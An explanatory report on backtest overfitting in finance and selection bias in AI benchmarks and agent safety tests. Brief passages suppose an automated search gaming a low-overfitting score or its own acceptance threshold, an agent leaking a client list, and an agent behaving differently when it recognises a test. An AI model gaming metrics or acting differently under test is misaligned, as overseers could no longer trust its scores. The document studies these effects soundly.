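| 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.04 |

When a search compares one good strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of 1, against 99 worthless ones on about four years of data, it usually picks a worthless one. Doubling the amount of data raises the chance of picking the good strategy much more than doubling the number of trials lowers it.

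To check the estimates, they calculated the same probabilities from extreme value theory. The selection can go wrong in two ways. The luckiest worthless trial may beat the good one in sample, with a probability calculated from the Gumbel distribution of the maximum. The good trial may also have more than twice its overall Sharpe ratio in one half, which makes its ratio in the other half negative. The PBO is the sum of the two probabilities. Across many combinations of Sharpe ratio, record length and number of trials, the average CSCV estimate differed from the calculated PBO by a mean of 2.1 percentage points and a median of 0.7. The largest error was an estimate of 24.7% where the calculation gave 14.8%. CSCV was too low in only one combination, by 0.1 points.

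These results are less reassuring than they look, because both methods used records with a fixed overall Sharpe ratio. Suppose 40 configurations each fail 10 of the 200 scenarios. One that fails only 2 in the first half must fail 8 in the second, so the winner on either half comes last on the other, and the PBO is 1. On fresh scenarios, the same configuration would have an even chance of ranking in the upper half. This explains why the PBO in the top row of the table is close to 1 instead of 0.5. *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, the guide to a software package that runs CSCV, reports a PBO of exactly 1 for 100 random trials whose overall Sharpe ratios were fixed in the same way.

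*A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* (2021) identifies this as a bias against the winner when all the candidates have nearly equal records, and finds a bias in the winner's favor when its record is far better than the rest. Both halves come from the same record, so a configuration that was lucky throughout the 200 scenarios will tend to win on both, and the PBO will be low. For equally good configurations, the two errors balance out over many test suites, but a company usually has only one suite.

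The paper also compared methods on real prices, using 200 trading rules and 1,000 days of the S&P 500 share index. The estimated PBO was 0.32 with CSCV, 0.44 with a method that reshuffled the price history, and 0.17 and 0.40 with two Bayesian models. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 on those 1,000 days but lost about 5% a year over the next 1,000.

The large number of splits can also make the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues put the estimation error below one percentage point with 16 blocks, using a formula that treats the 12,870 splits as independent. But the splits recombine the same 16 blocks, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for overlooking the strong correlation between their results. The formula measures how well the splits represent the one record they are drawn from, but another record of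 the same length could give quite a different PBO.

Still, the method can distinguish between two backtests that look alike. When the seasonal trading rule was fitted to random prices, its best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then generated new random prices with a real pattern of slightly higher returns in the first five days of each month. The best version now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than before, but the PBO was only 13%.

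### Good rank, poor performance

The PBO depends only on ranks, so it can be low even when the winner's performance collapses. In the AI-run search described by Gencay, the PBO was just 0.01, but the best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 in the later period. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner still ranked above them. In another of Gencay's searches, with 20 trials on a range of investment funds, the PBO was 0.80, a correct warning that the winner might do badly later. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

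Bailey and colleagues therefore also report the probability of loss, the share of splits in which the winner loses money out of sample. For an agent, the equivalent is the share of splits in which the winner's out-of-sample failure rate exceeds an acceptable limit. In the example with X, Y and Z, the winners fail 12, 11 or 6 of the 100 out-of-sample scenarios, so with a limit of 5% the share is 100%, and even Z, the most dependable of the three, isn't safe enough.

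### Hidden trials and hopeless ones

Bailey and colleagues name five limits on the method's use, all of which apply to agents. One is that researchers must include every trial they ran. Leaving some out distorts the ranks, just as dropping patients whom a drug failed to help would distort a drug trial. For the office agent, the matrix should include the configurations that engineers tried and abandoned.

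Adding trials that are certain to fail also distorts the result. Suppose the company in the example also tests three configurations with no safeguards, and each fails 20 scenarios in every block. When X or Y does worst of the original three, it now ranks fourth from the bottom out of six, which is above the median. The PBO falls from 33% to zero, although X, Y and Z behave as before.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) tested more than 20,000 settings of a neural network for trading and got a PBO of 1.7%. The PBO was 6.3% for the 1,512 settings in its later, narrower search alone. The broad search had included many poor settings, which made it easy for the winner to stay above the median. Hiding trials therefore usually makes the PBO too low if the company leaves out settings that could compete with the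 winner, but raises it if the company leaves out poor ones.

CSCV is harder to apply to a search that learns from its own results. Bailey and colleagues recommend giving each such search one column for its final result and leaving out the intermediate steps. The engineer who read ten failures and wrote ten narrow instructions ran a single search, so the matrix would have one column and there would be nothing to rank. If the company included all eleven versions, the last one would have no failures in any half. With ties going to the latest version, it would rank first both in sample and out of sample in every split. The PBO would be zero, even though that version fails on 5% of new scenarios. CSCV can't detect this overfitting because the engineer had already used the scenarios in both halves to write the instructions.

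*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses a check that may suit guided searches better. An AI agent develops a method for training a language model, and the researchers compress the method into a prompt of 4 to 64 tokens (word fragments). Five new agents then try to reproduce the result from that prompt, without seeing the original code or the validation data the first agent used to measure its progress. Improvements that depend on quirks of the validation data should disappear. Such a short prompt has room for a general rule about attachments but not for ten instructions about particular invoices.

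### Candidates that are all equally good

PBO can be high even when every candidate is good. If all the strategies have similar, high Sharpe ratios, small differences in luck decide the winner, and it may well rank below the median in the other half of the data. Bailey and colleagues describe this as overfitting among skilful strategies.

Safety tests run into this problem when scores are nearly perfect. Suppose the company's 40 configurations each have a true failure rate of 0.5%. In a half with 100 scenarios, each configuration has a 61% chance of no failures, so about 24 will typically tie for first place. The winner depends on the tie-breaking rule, and the PBO will probably be far above 5%. If a failure rate of 0.5% is acceptable, this does no harm, since the company could release any of the 40. If it isn't, the company needs many more scenarios or harder ones.

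The best AI systems often score too close together for a benchmark to separate them well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which this problem, called saturation, was high or very high in 29. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) argues that for agents the cause is often the pass-or-fail verdict, which is too coarse to distinguish the leaders even when the tasks still could. A graded score, such as how far the agent got in carrying out the hidden instruction, would produce fewer ties.

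### Searching for a low PBO

Bailey and colleagues call it a gross misuse to let the PBO guide the search for a strategy. The PBO can help judge a selection process afterward, but researchers who choose strategies to lower it will overfit to it as well.

An AI agent company could easily do this by adding weak configurations, as in the example above, by regrouping the scenarios until the winner looked consistent, or by changing the number of blocks. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* warns that the number of blocks can have a significant effect that isn't visible in the reported PBO. An automated system that builds configurations and gets a reward for a low PBO might find these tricks without anyone intending it. The company can reduce the risk by fixing the blocks and the list of trials before it computes anything, and by not using the PBO to guide the search.

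### Stable within the suite

The remaining two limits, flaws in the simulation and conditions missing from the data, affect both halves equally. A low PBO means that the choice of winner was stable within the suite, but it doesn't show whether the suite resembles real use.

A faulty scoring rule is one such flaw. The company's rules ignore the quality of the work, so a configuration that refuses to open any file would pass all 200 scenarios and win every split, with a PBO of zero. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar fault in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. (F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) The score for always answering "unsafe" depends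 only on the proportion of unsafe records, so it would be about the same in any half of the benchmark. The effect of leakage is just as stable. Gencay deliberately gave a strategy the next day's returns, and it also passed the PBO test.

For the office agent, a missing condition might be a new kind of attack or an update to the file-sharing software. If none of the 200 scenarios includes it, no way of dividing them will show how the agent would handle it.

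Agent rankings are often stable within a suite. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on public tasks and again on held-out ones. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.87, which means about 93% of pairs of entries came out in the same order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with an average correlation of 0.93. The paper adds that this agreement doesn't show that the ranking is valid.

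A configuration that consistently wins in one benchmark suite may do poorly in another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concluded that different agent-safety benchmarks produce contradictory rankings. Even if the benchmarks all agreed, they could miss the same problems, since 34 of the 40 behavioural benchmarks in that review ran in sandboxes.

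## What happened when backtested strategies were traded

If overfitting is common, strategies should do worse once their backtests end. Several studies tracked strategies past that point and found that performance fell sharply on average. Researchers disagree about the cause, because performance can also fall when markets change or when other traders compete for the same profit.

### Strategies written by the public

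Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a study by Quantopian staff, compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their performance on at least six months of later prices. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

Noise in the later results accounts for part of this. Over half a year, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true ratio would have explained only 11% of the variation. But noise can't account for all of it, because a machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation in data held back from its training. Volatility, the largest fall from a peak (the maximum drawdown)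 and hedging all predicted more than the Sharpe ratio did, though hedging may have helped only because of what the market did in those months.

Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests an author had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtest and later performance. Selection bias would produce this pattern, since every rerun is another trial. But this is only a correlation, and authors with weak ideas may have needed more attempts to get a good backtest.

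The winner of Quantopian's first contest described on the company's forum how he had built his entry. He searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks of the backtest period, put them in the strategy, and tuned one parameter to minimize the drawdown. The strategy did very well in the one-month contest, then failed as the market declined. Choosing past winners is a form of leakage, and counting his backtests would not have revealed it.

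### Products sold by banks

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied strategies that investment banks sold to clients. From a database of about 3,000 strategies, they kept the 215 with enough data, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). These averaged 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live operation. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median Sharpe ratio as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The median fall in the ratio was 73%, according to the study's abstract in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). Only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio.

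The researchers repeated the comparison using only the three years before and after each launch, in case the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 had caused the fall. The median fall was still 62%, and again 65 strategies had a negative live ratio.

Picking the best of many backtests could produce a fall this large by luck alone, but it would take a lot of them. A Sharpe ratio measured over 10.7 years has a standard error of about 0.31, so a drop from 1.20 to 0.31 is about 2.9 standard errors. By the formula for the expected maximum, a typical product would have to be the best of roughly 300 equally good, independent versions to fall that far. A bank could easily run 300 backtests, but versions of one idea are rarely independent, so selection probably isn't the only cause.

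The fall was 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting should produce this pattern, because a complex strategy has more settings to adjust. On their blog, Mathematical Investor, researchers who helped develop the tests for backtest overfitting describe this as arguably the study's most significant finding.

### A good year before launch

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, examined a much larger sample of 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025. The data came from Liu's employer, an asset manager. Liu scaled all returns to a volatility of 10% a year and compared the 12 months before each launch with the 12 months after it. The average return fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, so the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10. Liu regards this fall as a lower bound because the sample leaves out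 strategies that the institutions considered but never launched, and the returns are before trading costs.

Liu then asked how much of a good backtest was due to the strategy itself. Strategies of the same type tend to rise and fall together. For example, momentum strategies, which buy what has recently gone up, all do well in a year of steady trends. Liu sorted the strategies into seven types and measured each one against the average of the others of its type. The regression explained 14.8% of the variation in live performance for raw returns, but only 5.4% for returns relative to similar strategies and 3.2% for returns relative to market indices. Liu concludes that the backtests mostly captured a favourable period for the whole type, not skill specific to the strategy.

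The most direct evidence for this comes from sorting the strategies into fifths by how well their type had done in the year before launch. After launch, returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the weakest fifth and fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two strongest. The error margins are wide, but the pattern is what you would expect if institutions launch products after good years that don't last.

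The regressions are weaker evidence than they look. They include terms for each type and launch year, and those terms have less to explain once the average of similar strategies is subtracted, so the share of variation they explain would probably fall even if the backtests were as informative as before. Liu also reports that adding the benchmark return as a control barely changed the link between backtest and live returns. If the common market period had produced that link, the control should have weakened it. In another regression, Liu reads a positive coefficient as showing that strategies launched in strong markets lost more ground to similar ones, but by the paper's definitions it means that they lost less.

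Liu also checked whether institutions launched each strategy right after its own best months, and found that they did not. Returns just before launch were no higher than in random months from the preceding three years. This doesn't rule out overfitting, because picking the best of many versions by their whole backtest, which averaged 13.7 years here, would raise returns throughout that period, so the last few months wouldn't stand out.

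Volatility was higher after launch for 49% of the strategies, about what you would expect by chance, and the maximum drawdown was worse for 54%. Liu also used a model to try to predict which later strategies would fail. Among those designed mainly to earn returns, the model scored 0.81 at ranking which would fall furthest short of their backtests, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The score was high partly because a strategy with a very high backtest has more room to fall short. The model scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, at predicting which would lose money.

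### Overfitting, competition or changed markets

Academic research separates the causes better, because we know when a published strategy's data ended and when other traders could read about it. Finance journals have reported hundreds of company characteristics, such as a low share price relative to earnings, that seemed to predict stock returns. Researchers call these anomalies, factors or predictors. They usually test one with a portfolio that buys the stocks it predicts will have higher returns and bets against those it predicts will have lower returns.

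Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that researchers had tried so many of these characteristics that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false" (quoted in Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, 2023). They recommended that a new factor have a t-statistic (its average return divided by its standard error) of at least 3.0 instead of the usual 2.0. They based this argument on the number of trials, so they did not need data from after the original studies.

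McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors through three periods: the original study's sample, the months between the end of that sample and publication (56 on average), and the years after publication. Returns that came from luck in the original sample should disappear as soon as that sample ends, whether or not anyone has read the study. A decline caused by other traders reacting to the study should come mostly after publication.

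The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original sample. Compared with that, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias, since some traders probably knew of the results before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the papers. This explanation is supported by their findings that trading volume in the relevant stocks rose after publication and that returns fell less where the stocks were costly to trade. The additional decline remained after they allowed for general changes over time.

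In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. They then tried to predict the size of each strategy's fall from its year of publication, six signs of overfitting, and four signs that it was easy for competitors to copy. The year alone explained 30% of the variation, with newer strategies losing more. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%, and ease of copying added almost nothing.

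The useful signs of overfitting were the number of operations in the formula and the strategy's dependence on a few stocks or observations. The first fits the finding that complex bank products fell further. However, the study does not show that overfitting caused most of the average fall. The strongest predictor, the year of publication, fits both overfitting and faster competition, since recent researchers may have searched harder and recent competitors may have reacted faster. Also, a cause that affected every strategy equally would not explain any of the variation between them.

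Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen disagree that most factors are false. They built a dataset of 153 factors in 93 countries and found that 82.4% replicated, meaning that their average return was statistically significant. An earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang had put the rate at 35%. Much of the difference comes from choices about what to count:

| Change to the test | Replication rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier study | 35% |
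| Longer sample, more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Measure returns after allowing for exposure to the overall market | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a model that estimates all factors together | 82.4% |

The last model starts by assuming that every factor is worthless, and lowers all the estimates accordingly. It also pools evidence across similar factors, so a hundred factors with related results can be better evidence than one. Data from many countries helps separate real effects from luck, because a pattern that arose by chance in American prices is unlikely to appear in Japan too. Kelly and Pedersen also work at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods.

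The two sides are partly answering different questions. A factor replicates if its return is reliably above zero, even if it earns half of what the original study reported. Jensen and colleagues expect some decline because the best estimate of a true return lies between zero and the observed return. They found a somewhat larger decline than their model predicted, and say either competition or data mining could explain the excess.

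Evidence from other countries doesn't settle this. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and Müller that found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Competition may be strongest there, or researchers may have overfitted to American data. Falck and colleagues applied their American strategies to foreign markets and found Sharpe ratios 25% to 50% lower after adjusting for the smaller number of stocks, about the same as the fall after publication. Without that adjustment the fall was about 90%, so most of the apparent failure abroad came from comparing portfolios with different numbers of stocks.

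*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examined about 200 published anomalies. The table shows the median monthly return before trading costs. "Larger stocks" leaves out the smallest companies, which big investors can't easily trade.

| | All stocks | Larger stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

In the lower-right cell, the differences between anomalies are almost all due to luck. If every anomaly were worthless, the t-statistics would have a variance of about 1, and their actual variance was 1.09. Adjusting for luck lowers the estimated return of the best anomaly from 0.66% a month to 0.06%.

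Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were real but that competitors traded them away. Their comparison can't establish this, because it splits the data at the end of 2005 regardless of publication date. It therefore mixes the loss of returns that were due to early luck with the effects of publication and of cheaper, faster trading. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) makes the general point that falling returns alone don't show crowding by competitors, since chance or changes in risk, costs or the sample can produce the same decline.

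Of these designs, McLean and Pontiff's three-period comparison separates overfitting from competition most directly. It suggests that overfitting caused less than half of the decline in academic strategies' returns. That share may not apply to bank products, whose sellers choose which version to launch and when.

### One strategy, five simulators

Some of the gap between a backtest and live trading can come from the backtesting software. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtesting engines, which are programs that simulate trades and costs. They gave each engine the same instructions and prices, covering 30 groups of American stocks from 2020 to 2024.

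All five engines gave identical results on the one strategy with no trading costs. With costs, the largest difference in total return was below 0.5% for 12 of the 15 strategies but reached 3.7% for one that replaced its whole portfolio every month. Whether a strategy's Sharpe ratio was positive or negative never depended on the engine. Differences between working engines are therefore far too small to explain a fall of 73%. They also can't explain the Quantopian results, because Wiecki and colleagues used a single engine.

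These figures describe engines that the researchers had already checked and, in one case, repaired. One popular engine, Backtrader, divided the commission rate by 100 by default, so a user who entered 0.18% would pay 0.0018%. Before the researchers fixed this and a second fault, its result on the cost-free strategy differed from the other engines' results by 97%. Another engine stopped without an error message after 62 of 1,258 trading days, and the researchers excluded it. Yin and colleagues warn that a user with only one engine could get a plausible result and never notice such a fault.

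A company that tests agents can make the same check by running its scenarios in two separately built mock offices. If one office silently drops outgoing messages, the agent will seem never to leak anything there. But matching results wouldn't show that either office is realistic, since both could rest on the same wrong assumptions.

### What carries over to agents

The three-period design also suits agent tests. The company with the office agent could score its chosen configuration on the 200 scenarios it used to choose it, then on fresh scenarios before release, and finally in live use. The drop in score between the original and fresh scenarios would measure overfitting to the original ones, and the drop between the fresh scenarios and live use would reflect everything that differs between the mock office and real work. If the company skips the middle step, it can't tell whether it needs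 more scenarios or a more realistic office.

Liu's comparison with similar strategies can also be applied to agent tests. If a configuration passes 95% of the scenarios but most rival agents pass 94%, the score reflects how easy the suite is more than how safe the configuration is. Testing a deliberately careless agent on the same suite would help show how easy it is.

The effects of competition on trading strategies apply only partly to AI agents. An anomaly becomes less profitable as traders copy it, and a defence against hidden instructions may become less effective as attackers study it. But ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, don't involve an opponent who learns from the agent's release. The company can also repair a fault after release, while an investor can't restore a profit that other traders have eliminated.

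A bad backtest is often more useful than a good one. In the forum discussion of the Quantopian study, Jess Stauth, one of its researchers, said that backtests help rule out plainly unprofitable ideas and catch code that misbehaves. Likewise, if an agent sends out the client list in a mock office, the company has found a fault worth fixing, though a pass would not have shown that the agent was free of it.

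The size of the fall in finance, such as the 73% for bank products, does not carry over to sandbox scores, because market returns are much noisier. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, far longer than the company would need to write another 2,000 scenarios. Luck in choosing the winner should therefore matter less in a sandbox, at least for common failures.

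The agent tester loses this advantage when failures are rare. An agent that leaks the client list once in 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance of passing all 200 scenarios, but would leak it about ten times over 10,000 similar live tasks. Averages and medians work for an investor who holds many strategies, because gains on some can cover losses on others. They give little idea of how often the worst outcome occurs, which is what matters for a leak.

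The trading records can't be used to estimate how much an AI agent's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, because a trading strategy does not detect that it is being backtested.

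## Selection bias measured in AI benchmarks and automated searches

Luck is easier to measure on an AI benchmark than in a market. The tasks stay the same from month to month, competitors' trades don't erode the gains, and researchers can split one set of tasks in half and compare scores on the two halves. Most of the benchmarks below measure skill rather than safety, but picking the highest of many scores inflates the result in both cases.

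### How much of a top score is luck

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs from 12 public projects, and an agent passes a task if its fix works. Each leaderboard entry combines a model with its own instructions and tools, so it is one configuration, like each version of the office agent. In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, two tied for first at 79.2%. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates how much of that score came from luck with these particular 500 tasks.

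The method is a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data already in hand:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each one. For N = 500 the researchers used m = 268, which is N to the power 0.9, rounded down.
2. Rank all the entries on the drawn tasks and note the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all N tasks. The difference is usually positive, because the winner tends to be an entry that this draw happened to favour.
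4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), here 0.73, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. Subtract the result from the leader's score.

The draws have to be smaller than the benchmark because some entries are nearly tied. If two entries are equally good but one solved three more of the 500 tasks by luck, that entry would win too many draws of 500 tasks, and the estimated bias would be too small. Smaller draws are noisier, so a three-task lead matters less. But very small draws hide real differences, which makes the correction too large.

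The correction for the two tied SWE-bench leaders is 0.90 points, which lowers their score to 78.3%. This is the average of the corrections for first and second place, and the correction for first place alone would be 1.12 points. If all 173 entries were equally good and had independent errors, the expected-maximum formula would give a bias of nearly 5 points. The correction is much smaller because most entries are clearly worse than the leaders and entries tend to fail the same tasks.

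Even so, 0.90 points is more than many of the improvements developers announce. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.90 points. In the bootstrap draws, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time and the third-placed entry 26% of the time, so the data give little basis for ranking the three.

Across 14 benchmarks, the method's corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. The table shows six of these benchmarks, including three customer-service tests from Tau2-Bench.

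| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 |

Having few entries does little to prevent selection bias. Tau2 Airline has only seven entries, but with 50 tasks, its correction is more than three times SWE-bench Verified's. Tau2 Telecom's correction is small because its leader is well ahead of the other entries. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks, and the researchers estimate that reducing it to half a point on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,500 tasks.

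### How far to trust the correction

To check the method, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks into random halves, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Across 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points. The correction cut the average error to 0.73 points. Because a half-size benchmark has about 1.4 times the bias of the full one, the 2.38 figure overstates the bias on the real leaderboards.

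The correction was also much further off on some tests than it was on average. On the LiveBench instruction-following test, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high, but the correction removed only 4.6. On Tau2 Airline, the winner's score was 4.4 points too high, and the correction removed 5.9.

A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified allowed a stricter check, because the researchers knew every entry's true score. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The method reduced this error to 0.21 points, while a bootstrap with full-size draws reduced it to 0.46.

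The proof assumes that entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. The researchers call this an idealisation. The correction can be too large when one entry is well ahead. In a two-model example with a true gap of 10 points, the real bias was under 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points.

The correction also depends on the size of the draws. The researchers tried exponents from 0.4 to 0.9, and the one they had fixed in advance, 0.9, gave the smallest correction on every benchmark. With 0.4, the correction for first place would be 1.91 points instead of 1.12 on SWE-bench Verified, and 6.13 instead of 3.07 on Tau2 Airline.

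The method also assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population. Allowing for similarities between tasks from the same project made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, where the correction stayed between 1.12 and 1.20 points. But on Tau2 Telecom, the correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points after tasks were grouped by three types of customer issue, though three groups are too few for a reliable estimate.

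The calculation doesn't cover variation in an agent's behaviour from run to run, tasks that leaked into a model's training, or entries that a developer tested but never submitted. It corrects for only one kind of luck, which accounts for a few points. If the office agent passed 95% of its scenarios but only 75% of similar live tasks, selecting the best of 40 configurations would explain about three points of the 20-point drop, and the company would have to look for another cause for the rest.

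Three points still matter when failures are rare, since they can separate a measured failure rate of 2% from a true rate of 5%.

### Using the same test for years

Developers also reuse the same test repeatedly, adjusting their models to the results. Machine-learning researchers long feared this would ruin public benchmarks, but two studies from 2019 found much less damage than expected.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure, but accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than severe overfitting. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and a model that was one point better on the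 old images was typically more than one point better on the new ones. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the later gains should have shrunk on the new images.

In a later reply, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed most of the apparent overfitting to selection bias in the choice of new images. The new test set was supposed to match the old one in how readily people recognised the images, but the ratings used for matching were noisy. Some images were included because their ratings were too high by luck, so they were harder than their ratings suggested. They estimated that correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

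The other study used Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data during the competition and are ranked at the end by their scores on a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

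These results are good evidence that reuse alone does not necessarily make a test unreliable, but they come from conditions where overfitting was less likely than it is with the office agent. The old ImageNet test had 50,000 images. At 75% accuracy, the standard deviation from chance errors is 0.2 points on a test that size, compared with 3 points on 200 scenarios. Kaggle entrants also saw only a score for the public data, while the company's engineer reads the transcript of every failure and can write an instruction tailored to it.

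The ImageNet dispute is also relevant to a company that checks its winning configuration on new scenarios. The winner's score may drop only because the new scenarios are harder, or it may drop because the original score was partly luck. The company can distinguish these effects by running all 40 configurations on the new scenarios. Harder scenarios should lower every score, while luck in the original test should mainly affect the winner's drop.

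### Variants tested in private

Kaggle entrants can't choose their final score after seeing it, but some developers could on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard examined in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The researchers analysed about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

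"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the study grew out of their experience of submitting models to it.

On the Arena's scale, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would be about 13 points too high through luck alone, enough to turn a 50% win rate into 52%. Meta's variants presumably weren't all equally good, so choosing among them probably also improved the model. Someone who sees only the published score can't separate the two effects or know that 26 other variants existed.

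Singh and colleagues describe two problems that a correction for the number of variants would not fix. First, the Arena did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use, so the score could belong to a different configuration. Second, companies whose models appeared in more contests collected more of the visitors' questions and could train on them. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, far more than luck could add.

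"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would let outsiders count the trials, and all of the corrections from finance require that number.

### Searches that log every trial

An automated search can keep its own record of trials. In Gencay's system, every trading strategy has to pass through one evaluation step that logs it, so the number of trials is counted rather than estimated.

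The search with 102 trials, whose best Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gencay repeated it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which explored more varied ideas. It tried 39 distinct combinations of market signals, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1. Claude's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the search period and lost 29% in the later period.

One strategy that passed the evaluation was to hold all of a range of 39 investment funds. Its Sharpe ratio in the later period was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. A strategy with random weights also made 23% over the same nine years, but its confidence interval included zero and it had lost money in the earlier period, so the profit was no evidence of skill. A good result on new data can also be due to luck, especially when there is only one.

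A complete log doesn't protect against leakage. Fresh data, which expose lucky strategies, don't help either if they contain the same leak. Gencay's planted strategy, which used the next day's returns, had a Sharpe ratio of 35 in the search period and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. In the later period, its Sharpe ratio rose to 52 because the leak was present there as well.

### A threshold that the search can lower

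All these corrections come after the search ends. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) applied the correction during the search. After every trial, the system uses the deflated Sharpe ratio method to recalculate a threshold, the score expected from the best of N worthless strategies. It accepts a new strategy only if the strategy's score beats both the previous best and this threshold, then checks the final choice again at the end.

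Of the 37 searches with this rule, 36 reported no strategy that could be certified. All 16 searches without the rule reported a strategy. Yet for every strategy that any of the 53 searches selected, the 95% confidence interval for its later Sharpe ratio included zero. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so even a moderately good strategy could easily have had an interval that included zero. The rule changed what the system reported, but there was no clear sign that it led to better strategies.

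The threshold also gave the search something new to exploit. It equals √V × E[max], where V is the variance of the scores so far. A strategy with an average score adds one to the count, which raises E[max] slightly, but it also makes the scores less spread out, which lowers V. For N trials, Gençay shows that the relative change in the threshold is approximately

−(1 / 2N) × (1 − 1 / ln N)

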